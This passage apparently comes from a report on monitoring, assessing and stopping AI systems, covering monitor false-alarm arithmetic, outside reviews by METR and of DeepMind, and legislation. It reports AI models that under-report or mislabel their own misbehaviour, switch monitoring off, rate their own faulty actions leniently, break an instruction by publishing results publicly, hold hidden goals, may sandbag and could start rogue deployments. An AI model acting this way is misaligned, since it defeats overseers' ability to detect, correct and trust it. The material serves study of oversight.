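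Larger models asked after they have answered do better, but unevenly. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 20 models 524 questions and, after most answers, let them keep or withdraw each one. In eight models, the withdrawal rate was at least 15 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 showing the largest difference, at 39 points. Five others, four of them Google's Gemini models, kept almost every answer, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90 per cent of its answers although nearly all were correct, which is as uninformative as withdrawing none.

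Accuracy was a poor guide to how selectively a model withdrew its answers. Among the models Cacioli ranked, which excluded R1, GLM-5 had the most correct answers but came ninth for selective withdrawal, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth for accuracy and second for selective withdrawal. On six trick questions, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong and withdrew none of them. Each model took the test only once, and moving the cut-offs between categories by five points would reclassify about half of the models, so each model's category is less certain than the overall spread.

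### Models that review their own actions

Coding agents often review their own changes before anyone merges them into a program. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the action was its own. They used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and four datasets:

- code changes that either passed or failed a set of tests
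- insecure code that models had written after reading malicious comments planted in a program
- 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails
- a simulated office in which an assistant could leak confidential documents.

The model rated each action for correctness or risk under two conditions. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other condition, the action appeared in the model's own turn, and the model rated it in the same reply or the next one. Since the action was identical, any difference in the ratings came from how it was presented.

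The second format produced more lenient ratings. On one code-correctness test, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the rating came in the next reply, and 0.89 when it came in the same reply. Ratings rose most for faulty code, where a review matters most. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 in the original one. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

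Merely telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias came mostly from the structure of the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, which makes the bias easy to miss in testing. When Khullar and colleagues had a model rate another model's code, the AUROC was 0.99 in every format, so a developer who tested only on such code would overestimate the monitor and might set the wrong threshold.

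The tasks were short and simple, and few involved a model taking a seriously harmful action unprompted, so the size of the effect in long, real tasks is unknown. Copying the action and its history into a new conversation and asking for the rating there is an easy remedy in any case. The reviewer in the new conversation has the same knowledge, though, so a model may still accept its own mistakes, as in the medical-image study by Jin and colleagues.

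### Reports that a model volunteers

Using a reporting channel requires more of a model than giving a rating, because the model has to start the report itself. Golchin and Wetter gave four reasoning models tools to report their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The 150 test cases came in three kinds: science and mathematics questions with a hint that might sway the answer, similar questions with a hint presented as a leaked solution, and requests for advice where the user's age or another personal trait might skew the recommendation. GPT-5 read each complete session, including the model's written reasoning, and decided whether it warranted a report.

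When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16 per cent of the cases that warranted it. An instruction to use one of the tools at least once raised the figure to 87 per cent. When the instructions tied the model's evaluation to tool use, it reached 147 per cent, meaning that models filed more reports than there were cases to report. Of the 478 reported cases that GPT-5 rated medium or high severity, the models had labelled 474 as low. No model used the label "high". A recipient who sorted reports by the models' severity labels would therefore have put almost all of these cases at the bottom.

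The models also tended to choose lenient recipients. When they could report to an AI monitor or to a junior, senior or lead human reviewer, they sent most reports to the AI or the junior reviewer and almost none to the lead. In one condition, DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched monitoring off in 47 per cent of runs.

Golchin and Wetter attribute the low reporting rate to unwillingness, because all four models use tools competently. That does not quite follow, since a model may use tools well without classifying its own behaviour as something to report. The misbehaviour was also mild, and GPT-5's judgement was the only measure. Still, the results are a strong reason not to rely on voluntary reports alone.

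### Training models to admit faults

The best evidence for self-report comes from Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a school-level question, correctly or incorrectly, and then truthfully stated whether its answer was right. None of the conversations included a secret goal. They then gave the model four long tasks with a hidden goal in its instructions, such as sharing the user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep that goal secret.

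Before the training, the model always denied having a hidden goal. Afterwards, it almost always admitted the goal, and when it had none, it falsely admitted to having one in at most 1 per cent of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals found with the share of admissions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the goal's details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story did not reduce this.

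After the training, the model pursued the hidden goals and escaped a separate monitor about as often as before. Because those goals were written in its instructions, the experiment shows that training can make a model disclose what someone told it to do, but not that it will disclose a goal that emerged in training or an error it has not detected. The questions also came after the task, when the user's location might already have been sent. An operator who wanted a warning would have to ask them before the harmful step.

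The contrast with Golchin and Wetter's untrained models suggests that developers should train the model to answer truthfully and ask it direct questions at fixed points instead of relying on unprompted reports, though nobody has compared the two methods directly.

### What separate monitors and outsiders can detect

A separate monitor does not rely on the system to report its own behavior, and it can assess together many steps that look harmless individually. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI found that checks on single actions missed sequences that led to something the user would not have approved. It paused the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. In replays of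 a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

The monitor depends on the records it receives. It cannot detect a sensor fault that the system never logged, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that an earlier OpenAI system reviewed sessions only after they had ended. Such a review can protect the next session but comes too late for the one reviewed. Golchin and Wetter illustrate this weakness with the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in summer 2026.

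A capable general model is not necessarily a good monitor. In *AgentForesight* (2026), models followed runs by teams of AI agents as they unfolded and had to flag the step where a run went wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised false alarms on 43 per cent of the safe runs and GPT-4.1 on 86 per cent. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task raised them on 2.4 per cent. The test used the study's own collection of runs, so the small model might do worse on other systems.

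People outside the company can see effects that may be missing from its internal records, such as a drone hovering at a bedroom window. But they often cannot tell that an effect is a fault. During an internal test, OpenAI's long-running model was instructed to post its results only to the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. It published them on a public GitHub page belonging to a contest in training small models. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. They could not see the private instruction that the model had broken, so the submission would have looked to them like an ordinary contribution.

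Outsiders also miss dangerous actions that a safeguard blocked and small harms spread across many users. If an adviser model gives slightly worse recommendations to older users, each user has nothing to compare them with, but the company can compare thousands of conversations.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, and 10 of those actions are harmful. A monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Each day it catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the company has to pay for about 84 hours of work a day to find those 9 harmful actions.

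Overlooking this is a mistake security engineers call the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, reports that at one large operation only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. For clinical monitoring systems, *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites false-alert rates of 86 to 99 per cent. Staff who see mostly false alarms start to override alerts, including real ones.

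Test results can understate the share of alarms that are false if the test contains too many failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87 per cent of the test runs were failures, and 97 to 99 per cent of the alarms were real. One of the paper's detectors caught 63 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of successful runs. If only 5 per cent of runs failed, about a quarter of that detector's alarms would be real. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the share would drop to 6 per cent.

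The company could try to improve its single monitor, but for half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to cut its false alarms from 1,000 to 9 per million actions and still catch 9 of the 10 harmful actions. A second monitor that examines only the first one's alarms is usually easier to build, and it can be slower and more expensive because it examines only about 1,000 actions. In the table, the second monitor is also assumed to detect 90 per cent of harmful actions, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

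| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Both must agree, and they err independently | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Both must agree, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 8.1 | 300 | 2.6% |
| Either can raise an alarm, and they err independently | 9.9 | 11,000 | 0.09% |

An independent second stage cuts the daily work from 84 hours to an hour and a half, but raises the number of harmful actions missed from 1 a day to 1.9. Most of the benefit disappears if both monitors react to the same harmless oddities, which is the covariance problem from the previous section applied to false alarms. Letting either monitor raise the alarm reduces the misses to one every ten days, but it would produce more false alarms than the staff could handle. That arrangement suits cases where the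 response causes little disruption, such as a one-second delay before an action takes effect.

Alarm volumes can be low in practice. Tarre reports that OpenAI's system for coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of runs in five months, or at most about one in 10,000 runs. This alert rate does not measure how many harmful runs the system missed.

A false-alarm rate also means little unless readers know whether it is per check, per action or per task. Gao calculates that a 5 per cent rate per check becomes 40 per cent for a task with ten checks, if the checks err independently (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Under the same assumption, an agent with a rate of 0.1 per cent per action has a 63 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm during a harmless task of 1,000 actions.

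A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because it averages over all possible thresholds and the operator has to choose one. Gao tested a probe on an agent that had just read a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to do what the attacker wanted. Similar monitors detected 64 and 72 per cent at that threshold in two other tests, so this was the worst result rather than a typical one. It also came from one small model, and the 38 cases fell short of the minimum of 40 in Gao's plan.

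Setting a strict threshold takes a lot of data. Even if none of them sets off the alarm, an engineer needs 59 independent harmless cases to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of false alarms is at most 5 per cent, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a rate of 0.1 per cent, the same calculation gives about 3,000 cases.

### Designing the alert

An alert works only if its designers decide in advance what the monitor watches, when the alert sounds, who must respond and how fast, and what happens if the monitor fails. The table gives one possible design for the delivery drone and one for a company's coding agents.

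| | Delivery drone | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| What it monitors | Height, from an altimeter that the planner does not use | The whole run, including commands and outgoing files |
| Threshold | Below 40 metres away from a landing site | Two monitors agree, tuned to about 20 alerts a day |
| Deadline | The drone starts to climb within 12 seconds | The run pauses before the next upload or deletion, and a person responds within an hour |
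| Recipient | The fallback controller on board, with a copy to the control room | A security engineer on duty, with a copy to the user |
| If the monitor fails | The fallback controller takes over | Agents may read files but not upload or delete them |

The alarm threshold should reflect how many alerts the staff can handle and how much harm each false alarm does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends starting from the number of alerts the team can process. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated the work lost when a robot stops and starts again after each alarm. Its monitor caught 88 per cent of failures but also interrupted 7.25 per cent of successful attempts. The interruptions would have saved at least as much work as they wasted only if that second rate had been about 1 per cent or less. Even if the monitor had caught every failure, the limit would have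 been about 3 per cent. Because the calculation counts only lost work, a higher rate may be justified where a failure could injure someone.

False alarms do less harm when the response to a warning is milder. In *CURA*, stopping every run that the monitor flagged reduced the share of tasks solved from 80.3 to 72.3 per cent, while handing those runs over avoided the loss. Duracz and colleagues allow several thresholds for one danger, so that a low probability of trouble triggers a request for more data and a higher one triggers a change of course.

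The deadline for a warning depends on how soon the harm would occur. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that, for local protection, detection and response together must take less time than the hazard needs to become unrecoverable. The drone's warning therefore cannot go to a person first. A coding agent must be paused automatically, but the decision that follows can wait for someone with the knowledge and authority to make it. OpenAI's monitor alerts the user, who knows best what the task was for. But the user may want the task finished, or may have asked for the harmful action, so serious alerts should also go to a second person.

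A failed monitor is easy to overlook because it may raise no alarms, just like a working monitor when nothing is wrong. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers of health data who, on a day with few alerts, could not tell whether conditions were calm or the alerting system was miscalibrated. Better filtering makes failures harder to notice because it leaves fewer alarms. A monitor that normally raises 1,000 alarms a day is clearly broken if it raises none, but one that averages one alarm a day will raise none on 37 per cent of days even when it works perfectly.

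A regular signal from the monitor shows that it is running, but not that it still detects anything. To check detection, the company can plant known harmful examples, clearly separated from real actions. If it plants 20 a day, a monitor with a 90 per cent detection rate should flag about 18, and the company should investigate if it flags only 10. The company should repeat the full calibration whenever the model changes, because in *CURA* the false-alarm rate tripled when the researchers moved a monitor to agents built on a different model without changing the threshold.

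Until the monitor works again, the system should lose the abilities that depended on it. The coding agents could keep reading and drafting, but they would have to wait to upload or delete anything.

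## Assessment: deciding whether a system may keep running

When an alarm sounds in the drone company's control room, someone has to decide within minutes whether the affected drone may keep flying. The company also has to keep judging, over weeks or months, whether the whole fleet is safe enough to fly. It bases that judgement on the safety case, test results and the record of earlier alerts.

The two judgements depend on each other. If the fleet's safety case is weak, staff have less reason to dismiss an unclear alert. Thirty low descents in a month over the same kind of wire may be grounds to stop the fleet, even if each ended safely. An engineer who clears alerts one at a time can easily miss that pattern.

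### Two default rules for an unclear alert

Under the rule "continue unless danger is shown", the system keeps running while someone examines an alert, and stops only if the examiner finds danger. Under "pause unless safety is shown", it stops at once and resumes only if the examiner finds that it is safe. If the examiner cannot reach a conclusion, the system keeps running under the first rule and stays paused under the second.

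Suppose a harmful action by a coding agent costs $20,000. If an alert is real and the agent keeps running during the examination, the harm occurs 70 per cent of the time, either before the examination ends or because the examiner misses the danger. If the agent pauses, the harm occurs 10 per cent of the time, because the examiner sometimes clears a dangerous run by mistake. A pause after a false alarm costs an average of $180 in delayed or abandoned work. The examination costs the same whether or not the agent pauses, so it does not affect the comparison.

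If a fraction *p* of alerts are real, the expected cost per alert is 14,000*p* for continuing and 2,000*p* + 180(1 − *p*) for pausing. The two are equal when *p* is 180 / 12,180, or about 1.5 per cent. The table applies these formulas to three of the monitoring arrangements compared earlier.

| Arrangement | Alerts that are real | Cost per alert if the agent continues | Cost per alert if it pauses |
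|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.9% | $126 | $196 |
| Two monitors must agree, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 2.6% | $364 | $227 |
| Two monitors must agree, and they err independently | 45% | $6,300 | $999 |

A better monitor can therefore change which rule is cheaper, and so can the size of the possible harm. With the single monitor, pausing becomes cheaper once a harmful action costs more than about $33,000. After an unclear alert, the company could let an agent keep reading files but pause it before it deletes a customer's database.

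The calculation requires an estimate of *p* and an upper bound on the possible harm. The company has no reliable estimate of *p* just after it changes the model or the monitor. If either figure is missing, pausing is usually safer because its consequences are easier to bound. This holds only if the system can pause safely, and a drone in the air, for example, cannot simply stop.

Which rule is cheaper also depends on whose costs count. Suppose the company would bear only $5,000 of the $20,000 and its customers the rest. Pausing then saves the company money only if more than 5.7 per cent of alerts are real. With the middle arrangement in the table, pausing is cheaper for the company and its customers combined, but continuing is cheaper for the company alone. Staff who count only their employer's losses could therefore choose the wrong rule even if they estimate every probability correctly.

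### Who can judge the system as a whole

The same conflict of interest affects the standing judgement. Auditors call an assessment first-party if an organisation examines its own product, second-party if a customer examines a supplier's, and third-party if the assessor is independent of both. A development team's self-assessment and an in-house audit are both first-party, but an audit department that reports directly to the board is under less pressure from the people who want to launch. The table gives the usual strengths and weaknesses.

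| | Development team | In-house audit | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the design and its history best | Knows the company well and the model less well | Has to learn the system, but may know how other companies handle the same risk |
| Access | Complete | Complete, if the board insists on it | Whatever the company or the law grants |
| Incentive | Wants the product to launch | Depends on the company for pay, but not on the launch | Depends on who chooses and pays the assessor |
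| Speed | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Weeks or months |
| Authority | Can delay its own work, but managers can overrule it | Can take a dispute to the board | A regulator may be able to forbid operation, while a hired auditor can only report |

A customer has a stronger incentive than a hired auditor to look for faults, because it suffers if the product fails. A hospital that buys an adviser model, for example, has good reason to look for dangerous advice. But a customer's access depends on its contract, and a small customer may have little power to negotiate the terms.

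### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a test case for letting a company do much of an outside authority's assessment. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, delegate parts of that work to a manufacturer's employees, who stay on the manufacturer's payroll but act on the FAA's behalf. The agency gains expertise and staff it would struggle to hire, and the system operated for decades while flying became much safer.

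Boeing used this system to certify the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The FAA assessed MCAS with incomplete information. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. The US transport department's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of this change but key certification engineers did not. Some Boeing employees did delegated work for the FAA, and 39 per cent of those who responded to an internal survey in 2016 said they had perceived undue pressure. The House transportation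 committee obtained the survey during an investigation that ended in 2020.

Delegation does not explain everything, because the FAA's own engineers might well have accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a fault of this kind within about four seconds. That assumption was in line with FAA guidance.

After the first crash, the FAA also had to decide whether the aircraft could keep flying. It let flights continue while Boeing worked on new software, but ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for such a fault. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. China grounded the aircraft within a day of the second crash. On 12 March 2019 the FAA said it had no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one the next day, when new evidence linked the two crashes. In effect, it had followed the rule "continue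 unless danger is shown" for an aircraft that could kill more than a hundred people in a single crash.

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and supervisors face penalties if they interfere with employees doing delegated work.

### What AI companies promise about internal checks

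When Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined AI companies' safety frameworks, most of the companies had described fewer internal checks than Boeing had. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

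Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail.

Most of the frameworks also did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto on whether to stop a system, and they used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. An outsider could not use such a policy to predict whether the company would stop, or to prove afterwards that it should have.

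Companies could have improved their policies by adopting practices that others already used. A framework that matched the best company on each governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent for governance, compared with a median of 20 per cent. The gap was smaller for risk analysis, where the best combination would have scored only 39 per cent, possibly because the methods are still immature.

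These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company whose framework did not mention its good audit department would have scored zero. The criteria also come from a scheme that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped develop, so a low score partly measures how much a framework differs from that scheme. The results describe the policies of late 2025, and companies have made further promises since.

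### What each level of access allows an assessor to conclude

An outside assessor's access may range from reading a published document to working in the company's offices. The kind of access limits which conclusions the assessor can support.

| Access | What the assessor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the safety argument is consistent and its evidence relevant | Whether the company did further work that it did not publish |
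| Queries to the finished product | That a dangerous behaviour exists, if one appears | How common such behaviour is if none appears, and whether the model or a filter prevented it |
| Queries with safeguards off, plus the model's full written reasoning | What the model can do without filters, and often why it acted as it did | Whether the model held back, or left something out of its reasoning |
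| The model's internal numbers | Whether probes or further training reveal an ability that ordinary tests missed | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Internal records and staff | How supervision works in practice, and how the company dealt with earlier alerts | Anything that the records omit and staff do not mention |

Queries alone are a weak basis for declaring a system safe. If an assessor sends 10,000 queries and finds no harmful action, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about 3 in 10,000. For a company whose agents take a million actions a day, that could still mean up to about 300 harmful actions daily. The limit holds only if the queries resemble real use and the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

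An assessor with access to records could examine the real actions instead. But records can't fully replace the model. For example, the assessor has to try to evade a silent monitor to find out whether it works.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

A review of a Google DeepMind safety case illustrates how much outsiders can find with little more than published documents. DeepMind's document, from 2025, argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The argument had two steps:

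1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months, with six people each working one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers started and could comment on a draft near the end.

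Their most important finding concerned the first step, where DeepMind had reasoned that people under normal company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the model with human employees. They then looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let a bad change through without any stealth.

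The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of "severe harm", which included losses above $1 billion. The reviewers used their own definition because DeepMind had not given one. Both cases were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could do the same. But DeepMind's argument depended on the claim that normal oversight reliably prevents severe harm, and the cases undermine that claim.

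The reviewers also found gaps in the scope of the argument. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not state how long the conclusion would remain valid, although developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that would invalidate it.

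On the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Nothing ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Some of the criticism is weaker. The reviewers listed many departures from a method for structuring safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop and that DeepMind had not claimed to follow. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. If it was research, some of the gaps would matter less. They found no risk analysis or model of the system, but they could not know whether DeepMind had never made these or had not published them.

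### METR's assessment of four companies

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. They also gave METR confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

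METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February and March 2026 but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

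The assessment covered each company's overall use of AI rather than a single product, so METR can repeat it at regular intervals and include models that the company never releases. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential information it could publish, and then wrote the public report. The companies could not veto the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval.

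The companies still had considerable influence over what the public learned. A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the release of its confidential information, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR noted this only if it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for contesting removals because its work depends on good relations with companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

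Under these terms, a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. A company with bad results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that remained may be safer than average. The terms probably made the published account milder, so METR's unfavourable finding, that small rogue deployments were plausible, deserves more confidence than its reassuring one.

Contact with staff can also reveal problems that are not recorded in any document. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. In 2026, METR also reported two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outside testers attacked the company's internal monitoring. Both exercises uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities.

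### Arguments against outside assessors

Outside reviewers will never know a system as well as its builders do. The DeepMind reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing information that the company may already have had. But outsiders can notice assumptions that insiders have stopped questioning, such as the one the CrowdStrike example exposed in the claim about oversight. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that they do not adopt its blind spots.

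A more practical problem is the shortage of staff, though the number needed is manageable. If twelve companies each released four major models a year, and each model needed a review of four person-months, the work would occupy 16 people full-time (12 × 4 × 4 / 12). That covers one round of comments on a published document, and a deeper assessment would take much more work. Qualified people are scarce, but money may be less scarce. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

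Three months is also a long time when companies release new models every few weeks. The DeepMind review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the company issued the model's main safety documentation. Six people working full-time could have put in the same hours in less than three weeks. Regular assessments of the whole company, like METR's, also avoid holding up each release.

Companies also worry about secrets, and every assessor who holds confidential information is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Assessors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and copying nothing. When evidence must stay secret, Barrett and colleagues want developers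 to state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

Dependence on the company's goodwill is harder to fix by voluntary means, as METR's terms illustrate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued in a letter to the US Senate (ARI, 2026) that audits must be mandatory and independent, because voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow. A legal right of access would end silent withdrawals, but it would not ensure that staff volunteer information an assessor does not know to ask for, which was part of the FAA's problem with MCAS.

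A good assessment can still fail if the person who acts on it does not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood the system, but may no longer be, because AI can now write such documents and companies decide under time pressure. The paper proposes that decision makers show they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. It presents tests of these abilities, but nobody has taken them yet.

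### Legal powers to assess

The European Commission has the strongest powers described here that are already in force. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents do not settle whether the model complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate risks on a European scale. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so the Commission's authority over models used only inside a company is less certain.

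California relies more on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover internal use. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it was unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the penalty gives companies a reason to promise little. As passed in 2025, the law does not require an independent audit.

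At the federal level, companies have so far made voluntary commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors and each set up an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors' work itself.

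Congress is considering binding rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The outline includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and would let states adopt stronger protections.

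*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the discussion draft that followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead. MONITOR would also require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

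Government evaluators working inside a company would have better access than most outside assessors have had, and the company could not ask them to leave. They could still come to depend on its staff for explanations, as the FAA depended on Boeing's. The draft's timing is also a weakness, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. The Secretary might therefore have to decide whether to stop a model that the evaluators had not yet begun to test.

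## Mitigation: stopping, limiting or taking over from the system

A decision to stop a system prevents harm only if it takes effect in time. Someone or something has to detect the danger, pass the information on, decide what to do and start doing it. Together these steps must take less than the time to harm:

detection + communication + decision + action < time to harm

"Action" here means starting the manoeuvre, because the time to harm already excludes the manoeuvre itself.

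### A car that waits three seconds for an answer

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) when an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead, and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping takes about 19 metres (15² / (2 × 6)), so the car must start braking within 41 metres. It covers that distance in 2.75 seconds, which is the time to harm. Software on board that reacts in half a second stops the car 34 metres before the obstacle. If the car instead waits three seconds for a remote operator's command, it travels 45 metres before braking and hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h.

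A lower speed gives slower mechanisms more time to work. At 10 metres a second, the time to harm for the same obstacle is 5.2 seconds, and the remote reply would arrive soon enough.

Most of the delay in remote operation comes from the operator rather than the network. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies about their remote operators and published the replies (Markey's office, 2026). The driverless taxi company Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The car travels less than 4 metres in 250 milliseconds. With the time the operator takes to read the scene and answer, the total is "a matter of seconds". The office's report on the replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found a worst case of 500 milliseconds, at May Mobility, and treats such delays as a serious risk. They matter a great deal if the operator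 is steering, but much less if the operator is answering a question from a stationary car.

Waymo says it does not intend its remote assistance to prevent collisions. In a case the NTSB is investigating, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour (27 km/h) braked but still struck a child, who reported minor injuries. The remote agent became involved after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

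The opposite mistake is to act at once when there is time to wait. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless car from the company Cruise. The engineer Philip Koopman recounts in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the Cruise car sent a crash alert to its remote centre but began to pull over before anyone replied, dragging the person beneath it. Its software had misdiagnosed the crash, and standing still for a minute would have done little harm.

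### Runtime assurance and the Simplex design

When a person would be too slow, a separate machine can take over. Aviation engineers call this runtime assurance. It has four parts, which work as follows in the delivery drone:

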